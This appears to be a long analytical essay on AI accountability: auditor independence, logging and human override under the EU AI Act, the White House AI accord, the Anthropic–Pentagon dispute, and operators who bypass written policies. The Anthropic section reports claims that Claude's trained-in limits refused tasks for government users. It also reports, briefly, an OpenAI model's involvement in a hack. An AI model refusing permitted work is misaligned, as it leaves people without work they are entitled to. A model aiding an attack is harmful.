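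In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026), who runs the assessment firm Schellman, imagines a weak audit of an AI developer. The audit firm agrees to a narrow scope, tests only that, and issues a favourable report, which customers take as approval of the whole system. The firm may also have helped design the controls it is assessing. Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, say what they left out, and submit to outside review of their own work. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may do this work would probably bring it business, but the conflict of interest she describes is real.

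An auditor's access matters as much as who pays her. An auditor who can only send questions to a chatbot learns how it answers. With the change log, she can also learn who altered it, and with the weights, she can check whether the model in service is the one the company tested. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal for third-party assessment of leading AI companies, treats the auditor's independence and deep, secure and timely access as separate requirements. An appendix discusses the risks of letting the audited company pay for the audit, and other ways to fund it.

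Findings then have to reach someone who can act on them. If the agency's auditor reports only to the head of investigations, who wanted more cases, a critical report may be ignored. The ombudsman would be a better recipient. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. According to a New York Times report relayed by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, staff raised concerns about cybersecurity months before one of the company's models was involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the company ignored them.

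### The audit trial in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. In many regulated markets, firms choose and pay their own private auditors, as industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year randomised trial there. The trial changed the market for some plants' environmental audits so that auditors had an incentive to report accurately, and kept the other plants under the old system for comparison.

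Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figure was typically higher. The researchers call this system "largely corrupted". Under the new system, auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants responded by polluting less.

The drop in pollution is the finding most relevant to accountability. A plant has little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment if it can get a passing report whatever it emits, but it has to reduce its emissions to pass when the report is accurate. The trial therefore supports the argument that a credible record changes what people do beforehand. The trial assigned plants to the new system at random, so the result can't be explained by cleaner plants choosing more honest auditors.

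The false reports also clustered just under the limit. Honest measurements of many plants should spread out on both sides of it, so a cluster like this is suspicious even before anyone measures again. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern. If the permitted gap in error rates between two groups of applicants were 5 percentage points, and auditors kept reporting gaps of 4.8 and 4.9, some of those tests would be worth repeating.

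Repeating a random sample of audits is a strong deterrent even when the sample is small. Suppose a regulator repeats a share q of all audits, each chosen independently, and a repeat always exposes a false report. An auditor who files m false reports is then caught with probability

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If the regulator has a random 10% of audits repeated, an auditor who falsifies five reports has a 41% chance of being caught, and one who falsifies twenty has an 88% chance. For this to work, the regulator has to choose the sample after the auditor has filed the reports, and whoever pays the auditor must not also pay the people who repeat the audits.

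### How far the result carries over to AI

A private firm that wants to keep its client has the same conflict of interest whether it measures smoke or tests a language model, so the Gujarat result should put the burden of proof on anyone who says that company-paid AI audits will be honest. Disclosing the arrangement may not help much either. Plants in Gujarat normally chose and paid their auditors, and people's knowledge of this didn't make the reports true.

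The two cases differ most in measurement. Emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second person can measure them again. Some questions in an AI audit are similar, such as whether the threshold stayed within its range, whether the live hash matches the approved one, or how many log entries are missing. The trial's lesson should carry over well to these. But two honest auditors asked whether a model is deceptive can choose different tests and disagree, so a regulator who repeats the audit can't easily tell a false report from a weak one.

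A state has many plants, so an auditor who loses one client can find others, and a regulator can compare auditors with each other. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so an assessor who offends one of them may lose a large part of the market, and any scheme for assigning auditors has few companies to spread them across.

The trial also took place under a regulator that had a legal limit to enforce. Without such a limit, even an auditor with excellent incentives can produce an accurate report that has no effect.

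### Logging under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, as Jing notes, a high-risk system must be able to log events by itself for as long as it exists. The EU has postponed some high-risk duties, including this one as it applies to the benefits agency's fraud model.

With automatic logging, an operator can't forget to make an entry or decide that a change was too small to mention, but the log may still be incomplete. Jing's software logged automatically and still lost almost a third of its entries when eight programs were writing to the log. An automatic log may also be editable. An agency that buys a high-risk system should ask the vendor how many entries the log loses under the load the agency expects, and who can alter the log.

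The agency also has to decide who keeps the log. The vendor may be unable to see how the agency uses the model, which would leave the agency holding the only record of its own conduct. Sending the log's latest fingerprint to the ombudsman each day would make that record much harder to rewrite and would cost almost nothing. The agency should keep the log for at least as long as people can file complaints, since an applicant may learn only much later that a changed threshold delayed her money.

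### The White House accord

In the United States, the companies that build the most advanced models have promised outside audits without a law that requires them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

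- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

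As written, this separation is sensible, and it keeps monitoring apart from auditing. The wording became looser in December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that each company will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". An auditor who did the monitoring would run part of the first layer and also assess it in the third.

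The deadlines are also in an odd order. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company has until 31 December 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. It has until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aims to have its board committee meet by the same day to review compliance. So a company can hire an auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will apply. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so the committee may well meet before the audit is complete.

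The accord leaves most questions about independence to the companies. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Desai points out that the text doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that developers remain free to set the scope and scale of their own oversight. They can therefore also decide how much of the log an auditor sees.

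The findings go to a committee of the company's own board. Such a committee can be a real forum because a board can dismiss executives, but it is a weak one if a single owner can replace the directors. The public may never learn what the committee read. The accord imposes no consequences from outside the company. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and according to Duball the White House announced no means of enforcement.

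There is a case for starting this way. Trump argued that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, and qualified assessors are indeed scarce. Congress has not agreed on a law, so the realistic alternative in 2026 may have been no commitment. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start, and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

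The companies could fix the weakest part without waiting for Congress. All six could pay into a common fund, run by a body that none of them controlled, which would choose and pay the auditors and set their access. An auditor could then report bad news about one company without risking the next contract.

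## The right to override

An auditor who finds that a low threshold is delaying payments to honest claimants can report the problem, but she can't release the payments. Releasing them requires the right to override, which covers three powers: stopping a system, replacing one of its outputs, and suspending a rule that limits its users. An organisation that combines all three in one "override" role will probably give somebody more power than the job needs.

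### Three powers with one name

| Power | Example at the benefits agency | Who should hold it | How fast it must work | What the record must show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the system | Switching off the fraud model and handling claims by hand | Everyone who monitors the system; only the deployer can restart it | Before the harm spreads to many more people | Who stopped it, when and why, which version was live, and who restarted it |
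| Replace one output | Releasing the claim that scored 0.74 | Someone who knows the case and gains nothing from more investigations | Before the output takes effect, or while it is still reversible | The model's output, the human's decision and the reason |
| Suspend a rule | Letting an investigator open a file outside her region | A senior person who doesn't benefit; in an emergency, the user herself | Within hours normally, within seconds in an emergency | The rule, the user, the reason, the start and end, and a reviewer's verdict |

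Many people should be able to stop a system, but only a few should be able to restart it, because a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. Lowering the agency's threshold to 0.70 added about 500 investigations a month, or 17 a day. If an employee had noticed the problem but waited a week for a manager's signature, over 100 more claimants would have temporarily lost their payments.

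A system also needs a safe state to stop in. The agency can go back to handling claims by hand, but a robot that loses power while carrying something heavy may drop it. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put the power to interrupt a robot in a separate layer of software, outside the AI agent that controls it. In simulated trials where conditions changed partway through a task, robots carried on unsafely every time without the layer and 22.2% of the time with it. The layer detected only about 61% of violations as they happened, and nobody can use a stop button in response to a fault they haven't noticed. The researchers didn't test the design on physical robots.

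Anyone who replaces a model's output needs to know the case. The log has to keep both the model's output and the human's decision, since an auditor who sees only the final result can't tell whether it came from the model or the human.

Suspending a rule needs the most care, because the system keeps running without that protection. The person who wants the rule suspended shouldn't normally be the one who decides, and the suspension should end automatically after a fixed time.

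### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. It will apply to the agency's fraud model on the postponed timetable. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

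- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs of trouble
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

The list in Article 14 covers stopping a system and replacing an output. It doesn't cover suspending a rule that limits users, so a deployer has to design that power without its guidance.

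Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. An agency could install a well-designed override button but give the person responsible for overrides so many cases that she never has time to use it. The agency would then have trouble showing that she had the necessary support, but it would have to show this only if a regulator asked.

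Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people with the necessary training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, as at a passport gate.

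Requiring the two people to confirm a match "separately" makes the second check much more effective. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and they judge independently, both will confirm only 1%. If the second person sees the first one's answer and copies it, the figure stays at 10%. The Act's recitals allow both people to come from the same organisation, and one of them can be the person running the system, so they may well share a manager and a performance target. The Act does require the system's log to identify them.

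The two-person rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The argument for the exception is speed, for instance when police are looking for a kidnapped child and have only one officer at the screen.

### Break-glass access in hospitals

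Hospital access controls normally keep staff out of the records of patients they aren't treating, but an unconscious patient can't wait while a doctor finds an administrator. Break-glass access, named after the glass over a fire alarm, lets the doctor skip the normal permission check on the understanding that someone will review her decision afterwards.

Røstad and Edsberg's *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006) analysed a month of logs from hospitals in central Norway, where staff could authorise themselves to open a record if they gave a reason. About 43% of the 12,258 users did so, and they opened the records of 54% of the roughly 99,000 patients in the data. The log of these exceptions had about 295,000 entries.

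The researchers concluded that staff used break-the-glass access too often and too widely for it to count as exceptional. They also judged it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, partly because of its size and partly because staff chose ready-made reasons or typed uninformative ones. The hospitals had a complete record of who had broken the glass, but no one could realistically carry out the review that was supposed to justify the access.

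The study is twenty years old and covers one region. It shows how badly break-glass access can work, but not how often it works that badly elsewhere.

### Why a daily exception stops identifying misconduct

Suppose that in a given month staff make m improper uses of the exception and l legitimate ones. The share of uses that are improper is

m / (m + l)

With 295,000 uses, 50 of them by staff snooping on neighbours or celebrities, one use in 5,900 is improper. A reviewer who checks 500 entries at random has about an 8% chance of finding any of the 50. If the hospital cut legitimate uses to 450 a month and the snooping continued, one use in ten would be improper, and the reviewer could check all 500 entries.

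Routine use also weakens the case against anyone caught snooping. Breaking the glass would need explaining if it were rare, but when almost half the staff do it every month, a snooper can say that this is how people work there, and a disciplinary panel has little reason to disbelieve it.

The best remedy is to turn predictable exceptions into ordinary permissions. If night nurses use the emergency override for every patient who arrives from the emergency department, the software can give them access at the time of transfer. Røstad and Edsberg recommend using the log to find cases that the normal access rules missed.

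Software can also sort the entries before a person reads them. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes a method that uses other hospital data, such as appointments, to work out why somebody opened a record. It could explain more than 94% of the accesses in a log from the University of Michigan's health system. A similar success rate on 295,000 exceptions would still leave about 17,700 to read, so sorting works best after the hospital has reduced the number of exceptions. An appointment also shows only that a doctor had a reason to open the record, and she may have opened it for a different one.

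### Anthropic's usage limits

In 2026, Anthropic and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) had a major dispute over whether anyone outside the US military should be able to refuse an exception.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through the software company Palantir in November 2024, according to the court ruling quoted in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the defence department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed many uses that the commercial policy didn't, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

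Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the policy "a purely contractual limit", which makes it a written policy in the sense used here. Claude Gov has a safeguard that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the safeguard can't intervene.

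Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a federal appeals court, states that once the Department has deployed Claude on classified systems, the company can't see how anyone uses it, alter it or shut it off. Some vendors can cut off a customer, but Anthropic says it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for Claude on those systems.

In autumn 2025 the Department demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that existing law didn't yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and in early March he designated it a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence contracts.

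### The Pentagon's case

The Department's central fear was that Anthropic would hold an "operational veto". A memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Several other arguments supported the designation:

- Anthropic trains some limits into the model itself. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that such limits had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once.
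- Government lawyer Sharon Swingle told the court that the software might contain red lines "that the government isn't aware of", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.
- Michael said that in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line.
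- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which left the Department unsure whether it could rely on the product.
- The Department depended on Anthropic for regular updates, as the April court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) points out.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor who reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. The Department also had other suppliers. According to the law firm Jones Walker, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, agreed in May to "lawful operational use" of their systems on classified networks.

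Anthropic disputes most of this. It says it never asked for a role in approving operations. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* quotes a clause the company offered that disclaimed any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the operation. The company also argues that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Department's terms.

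The government's claim about a mid-operation shutdown was its weakest. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed models, and said the government had backed away from that part of its case. However, Michael later listed ways the company could affect a model after delivery. Anthropic replied that its engineers could reach a deployed model only with the Department's permission and under its supervision.

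The concern about trained-in limits is stronger, because nobody can suspend them in the field. The Department tests every model before approving it, but a test finds only the refusals that its prompts trigger. Even so, the best-documented case is weak evidence about Claude Gov, because it involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The concern also applies to every large language model, and a contract allowing all lawful uses would not remove a refusal trained into the model.

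If Michael's account of the December meeting is right, the arrangement for exceptions was bad, whatever the merits of the limits, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. A contract could instead let a named senior official suspend a limit for a fixed period and require a cleared inspector outside the chain of command to review each suspension. Anthropic might still refuse, since it objected that the uses were unsafe, whoever approved them.

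### The state of the litigation

Hegseth had used two different statutes, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. On 27 August 2026 the district court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims under the first statute. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the second statute. The majority held that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

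On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

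### Who held the four rights over Claude

| Right | Who held it on classified networks | What was left to Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy | The Department, which approved each model after its own tests and those of cloud providers | Supplying a model or declining to |
| Tune | Anthropic before delivery, through training; afterwards presumably the Department and its contractors, through prompts and settings | Training a replacement, which needed fresh approval |
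| Audit | The Department, which controlled the prompts and could test the model | Answering the Department's questions |
| Override by stopping Claude or replacing an output | The Department | Nothing |
| Override by suspending a usage limit | Anthropic, on paper | Agreeing to an exception, without being able to detect or block a breach |

The Department therefore held almost every power that a computer could enforce. Anthropic had a contractual right to refuse exceptions but no right to audit, so it couldn't have known whether people were requesting the exceptions they needed.

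The right to override mattered after a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran. The military's targeting system, Palantir's Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

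Amodei's answer is consistent with what his company told the court. It also means a parliament or journalist who questions Anthropic about the strike will learn very little, because the records belong to the Department. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. An auditor with a security clearance and a duty to report to Congress could establish whether Claude was involved without giving Anthropic any say over operations.

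### When people overrule a risk score

People who have the right to override an AI system don't necessarily use that right well. The best field evidence comes from American judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial, often with a score that estimates the risk.

Kentucky made such scores a mandatory part of the decision in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) used data on more than a million criminal cases and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of release without money bail for black defendants than for similar white defendants at the same moderate level of risk.

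These findings don't settle whether the overrides were mistakes, because a judge may know something the score leaves out. This is hard to check because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem by comparing judges who differ in how readily they release people. It found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to recent dramatic events.

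*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results for hotline workers who decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to display some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. It probably helped that they could weigh the score against the caller's report and the family's file.

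Together, the studies suggest giving the right to replace outputs to people who have information the model lacks, and then checking how their overrides turn out. A raw count of overrides is a poor measure, because someone who never disagrees with the model may be inattentive and someone who often does may be adding errors or prejudice. If the log records the model's output, the human's decision and the eventual result, an auditor can tell whether either problem applies to a particular person, although she will need many cases to be confident.

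### The overrider who only takes the blame

A more fundamental objection is that an overrider may take the blame without having had real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish compares such a person to the crumple zone of a car. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but she argues that the human who absorbs the blame protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

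One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and with unreliable readings. They made serious mistakes, and all 228 people on board died. Elish acknowledges these mistakes but argues that automation had left the pilots with less practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them when flying by hand was hardest.

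In the benefits agency's case, the objection is that naming an overrider could make accountability worse. If a wrongly flagged claimant loses her home, the head of investigations and the company that built the model can both blame the person who, according to the log, could have released the money and didn't. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), adds that requiring human oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable, because it promises a check that people are often unable to perform. Some systems have no override, so their operators at least can't be blamed for failing to use one.

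The objection holds for many existing roles. Answering it requires giving the overrider enough time, information and authority to be blamed fairly, and the agency can test whether each is sufficient.

The time an overrider has for each case depends on how many cases the system flags. An overrider who works 140 hours a month and reviews 400 flagged claims has 21 minutes for each. If an operator lowers the threshold to 0.70 and the number of flags rises to 900, she has about 9. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the new threshold requires 300 hours of work a month, or slightly more than two full-time reviewers. The deployer should therefore tie the permitted range of thresholds to the number of reviewers, so that an operator can't make the review nominal by changing the threshold.

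A reviewer who can override the model needs the applicant's file, the score, the threshold, the model's error rate on similar claims, and at least one source the model didn't use, such as a phone call to the applicant. Without an independent source, she can only repeat the model's reasoning or guess. She also needs to learn how her earlier overrides turned out, or she can't improve.

Authority means that she can release a payment without asking anyone who benefits from more investigations, and that a reasonable override doesn't count against her if it turns out badly. She should also be able to stop the model when she sees the same error repeatedly. Otherwise she has to correct the error one claimant at a time and will be held responsible for the ones she misses.

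People also lose concentration when a system is nearly always right, and extra time alone won't fix that. The agency can measure this by adding invented claims with deliberately wrong flags to a reviewer's queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches 18 out of 20, the ombudsman can reasonably ask her to explain a real wrong flag that she missed. If she catches four, and her colleagues do no better, the ombudsman should ask whoever designed the job to explain it instead.

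## Operators who bypass written policy

The benefits agency could write a rule that operators must get a colleague's agreement before they lower the threshold, without enforcing it in software. The value of such a rule depends on how often people knowingly break it.

### What counts as a bypass

A person bypasses a written policy when they do something it forbids, or skip something it requires, while knowing the rule and without permission from anybody entitled to waive it. Their reason doesn't matter, so a well-meant breach is still a bypass. Other events can leave exactly the same line in the log:

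| Before the threshold went down to 0.70 | What it is | Who has most to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator knew the rule and asked nobody | Bypass | The operator |
| A colleague agreed to 0.75, and the operator mistyped it | Error | The operator, though a better form might have caught the slip |
| Nobody had told the operator about the rule | Ignorance | Whoever should have told them |
| The team's manager waived the rule for a week because of illness | Authorised exception | The manager |

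Defeating a technical control, for instance by stealing a signing key, is a separate problem from ignoring a written policy. xAI said that someone "circumvented" its review of Grok's prompt, but never said whether that person had defeated a technical control or only ignored a written rule.

Good data on how often operators break rules about tuning is hard to find. The best evidence concerns people in similar positions, including office workers, police officers, hospital staff and one military customer of a cloud company. In each case, the software did not prevent them from violating the policy.

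### Office workers who use AI against the rules

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a University of Melbourne study with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025 they surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries, including 32,352 employees. The samples generally matched each country's adult population by age, gender and region.

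Among employees who use AI, 44% admitted to having "used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines" at work. When asked how often, 13% answered rarely, 31% answered sometimes or more often, and the remaining 56% answered never.

Some respondents may have broken the rule without knowing about it at the time. On another question, 56% said they had used AI tools at work without knowing whether it was allowed.

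A 2026 survey came closer to measuring bypass because it covered whether workers believed policy permitted their AI use. That April, Wakefield Research questioned 1,250 office professionals outside IT in Australia, Japan, the UK and the US, all at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) reports that 66% had used AI tools at work despite believing that company policy did not permit it. The article paraphrases the question, and describes the 66% once as a share of all the professionals and once as a share of those who have used AI. PagerDuty, which commissioned the survey, sells software to IT departments and benefits if companies worry about uncontrolled AI.

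The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show that rule-breaking rose from 44% to 66% in a year. Surveys with other wordings produced other figures. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that up to a third of 6,000 employees at large organisations surveyed by Lenovo used AI without oversight from the IT department. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* reports that 76% of 1,020 employees surveyed for the careers site Resume Now used AI tools they had found themselves. But 41% of workers in that survey had received no tools, training or guidance from their employer, and many of them may have had no rule to break.

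About half of the employees in the Melbourne study had put company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools. Gillespie and colleagues found such behaviour among 67% of those whose employer had banned generative AI, 56% of those whose employer had a policy on it, and 33% of those with no policy. They suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

Employers could also be banning AI in response to the problem, either after a leak or because their staff handle sensitive data. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Part of the gap may also come from the survey questions, because employees without a policy have none to break.

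Self-reports can understate or overstate rule-breaking. Gillespie and colleagues think their figures may be too low, since people dislike admitting to misconduct even anonymously. But an employee who misunderstands a policy may report breaking a rule that doesn't exist. The percentages also count people, not acts, so someone who pasted one customer's email into a chatbot last year counts the same as someone who does it every hour. An employer could get a more reliable estimate by comparing anonymous answers with its network logs.

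### Arrests on a facial-recognition match

Police facial-recognition software compares a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Police standards commonly treat a match as a lead that officers must back up with other evidence before they arrest anyone. The software can't enforce this rule because officers make arrests outside the software.

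In January 2025 The Washington Post published an investigation into what officers did with these leads. *Arrested by AI* (Online Journalism Awards) says the Post's reporters interviewed dozens of people and made extensive public records requests. They identified 75 departments that used the software and had records from 40 in which matches had led to arrests. *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests* reports that only 23 of those departments provided enough detail to judge, and that nearly two-thirds of the 23 had arrested people without corroborating evidence. Fortune (2025) puts the number that did so at 15 departments in 12 states and says they ignored municipal standards.

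The two-thirds figure is a share of departments, not of arrests, so a department that made one such arrest counts the same as one that makes them every week. At least 15 of the 75 departments, or a fifth, had made such an arrest. The number of cases in which officers complied is also missing, because an officer who gets a match, checks the man's alibi and drops the lead makes no arrest and won't appear in a search of arrest records. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often officers follow the rule.

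The Post also found eight people whom police had wrongly arrested after a match. It said they were probably a small sample, because most departments don't have to disclose that they used the software, according to Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025). The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, has since put the number at more than a dozen, though the rise may reflect more discoveries rather than more mistakes.

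Some of these officers may have thought they were complying. In six of the Post's eight cases, police relied on problematic witness statements, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Arrested by AI* (2025). In a typical procedure, police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up with others and ask a witness to choose. The witness's choice adds very little corroboration, because the software picked that face for its resemblance to the culprit's, so an innocent match will usually look more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do. The ACLU of Georgia attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. An officer who compares the two pictures by eye has the same problem, because he is repeating the software's test after seeing its result.

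An officer who sincerely believes that a line-up satisfies the policy has made a mistake, and the remedy is training. An honest mistake is harder to believe in the case of Nijeer Parks. According to lawsuit documents described in Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases*, DNA and fingerprint evidence pointed to another potential suspect. The Post found no sign that police ever charged that man.

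Some officials defend police who act on uncorroborated facial recognition matches. In Florence, Kentucky, police did so in at least four cases, with mixed outcomes, and the local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, stood by their judgement in identifying suspects. *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, blames police practice and says the technology depends on trusting police to use it ethically. Any tool whose only safeguard is a written policy depends on the same kind of trust.

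### Borrowed passwords in hospitals

Many countries require each member of a hospital's medical staff to have a personal user ID and password, so that the log shows who opened or changed a patient's record. The software checks the password but can't identify who typed it. This technical control therefore depends on staff following a written policy against sharing passwords.

Hassidim, Korach and colleagues asked 299 medical staff four questions online for *Prevalence of Sharing Access Credentials in Electronic Medical Records*. Medical Xpress' *Sharing passwords is widespread among medical staff* (2017) reports that 73.6% had obtained a colleague's password. According to Credentialing Resource Center's *Study*, 171 people estimated how often this had happened, giving an average of 4.75 times each, or about 812 occasions on which the log may have recorded the wrong person. All of the residents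 (doctors in specialist training) had obtained a colleague's password, compared with 83% of interns and 77% of students.

Healthcare IT News' *EHR password sharing rampant among hospital staffs, study says* quotes the researchers describing their survey as open and internet-based. Such a survey doesn't draw a random sample. People familiar with password sharing may have been more likely to answer, which would make 73.6% too high for hospitals in general. The study shows that sharing was common among those who replied, but not how much of it did harm, because a resident who borrowed a login to order an urgent test would give the same answer as one who borrowed it to read a neighbour's file.

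It is hard to get a better number from hospital logs, because a borrowed login looks like an ordinary one. An auditor could compare the logs with staff rosters and look for accounts that were active in two wards at once or while their owners were off duty. This would find only some cases, since people often borrow the login of a colleague on the same shift.

Shared passwords damage accountability more than most bypasses do. An office worker who pastes data into a chatbot breaks one rule, but a doctor who uses a colleague's login also causes everything she does next to be recorded under the colleague's name. The Medical Council of NSW's *Have you ever used someone else’s credentials* warns doctors in the Australian state that if a colleague uses their login, "the digital trail points squarely to you". A hash-chained log wouldn't help, because hash-chaining only reveals changes made after an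 entry is recorded, and these entries have the wrong name from the start.

Password sharing can also defeat two-person approval. An operator at the benefits agency who proposes a threshold of 0.70 can approve it herself if her colleague has lent her his password. The log will show two accounts, so the k-of-n rule will appear to have been followed.

Staff who overused emergency access at the Norwegian hospitals at least did so under their own names. If a hospital makes such access slow or embarrassing to use, staff may borrow passwords instead. Its emergency log would then have fewer entries, and its auditor would have worse evidence.

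### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A customer can also bypass a supplier's policy. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Sources in the unit described the system's scale as "a million calls an hour", and the archive held up to 8,000 terabytes, according to *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a Guardian article in the Irish Examiner.

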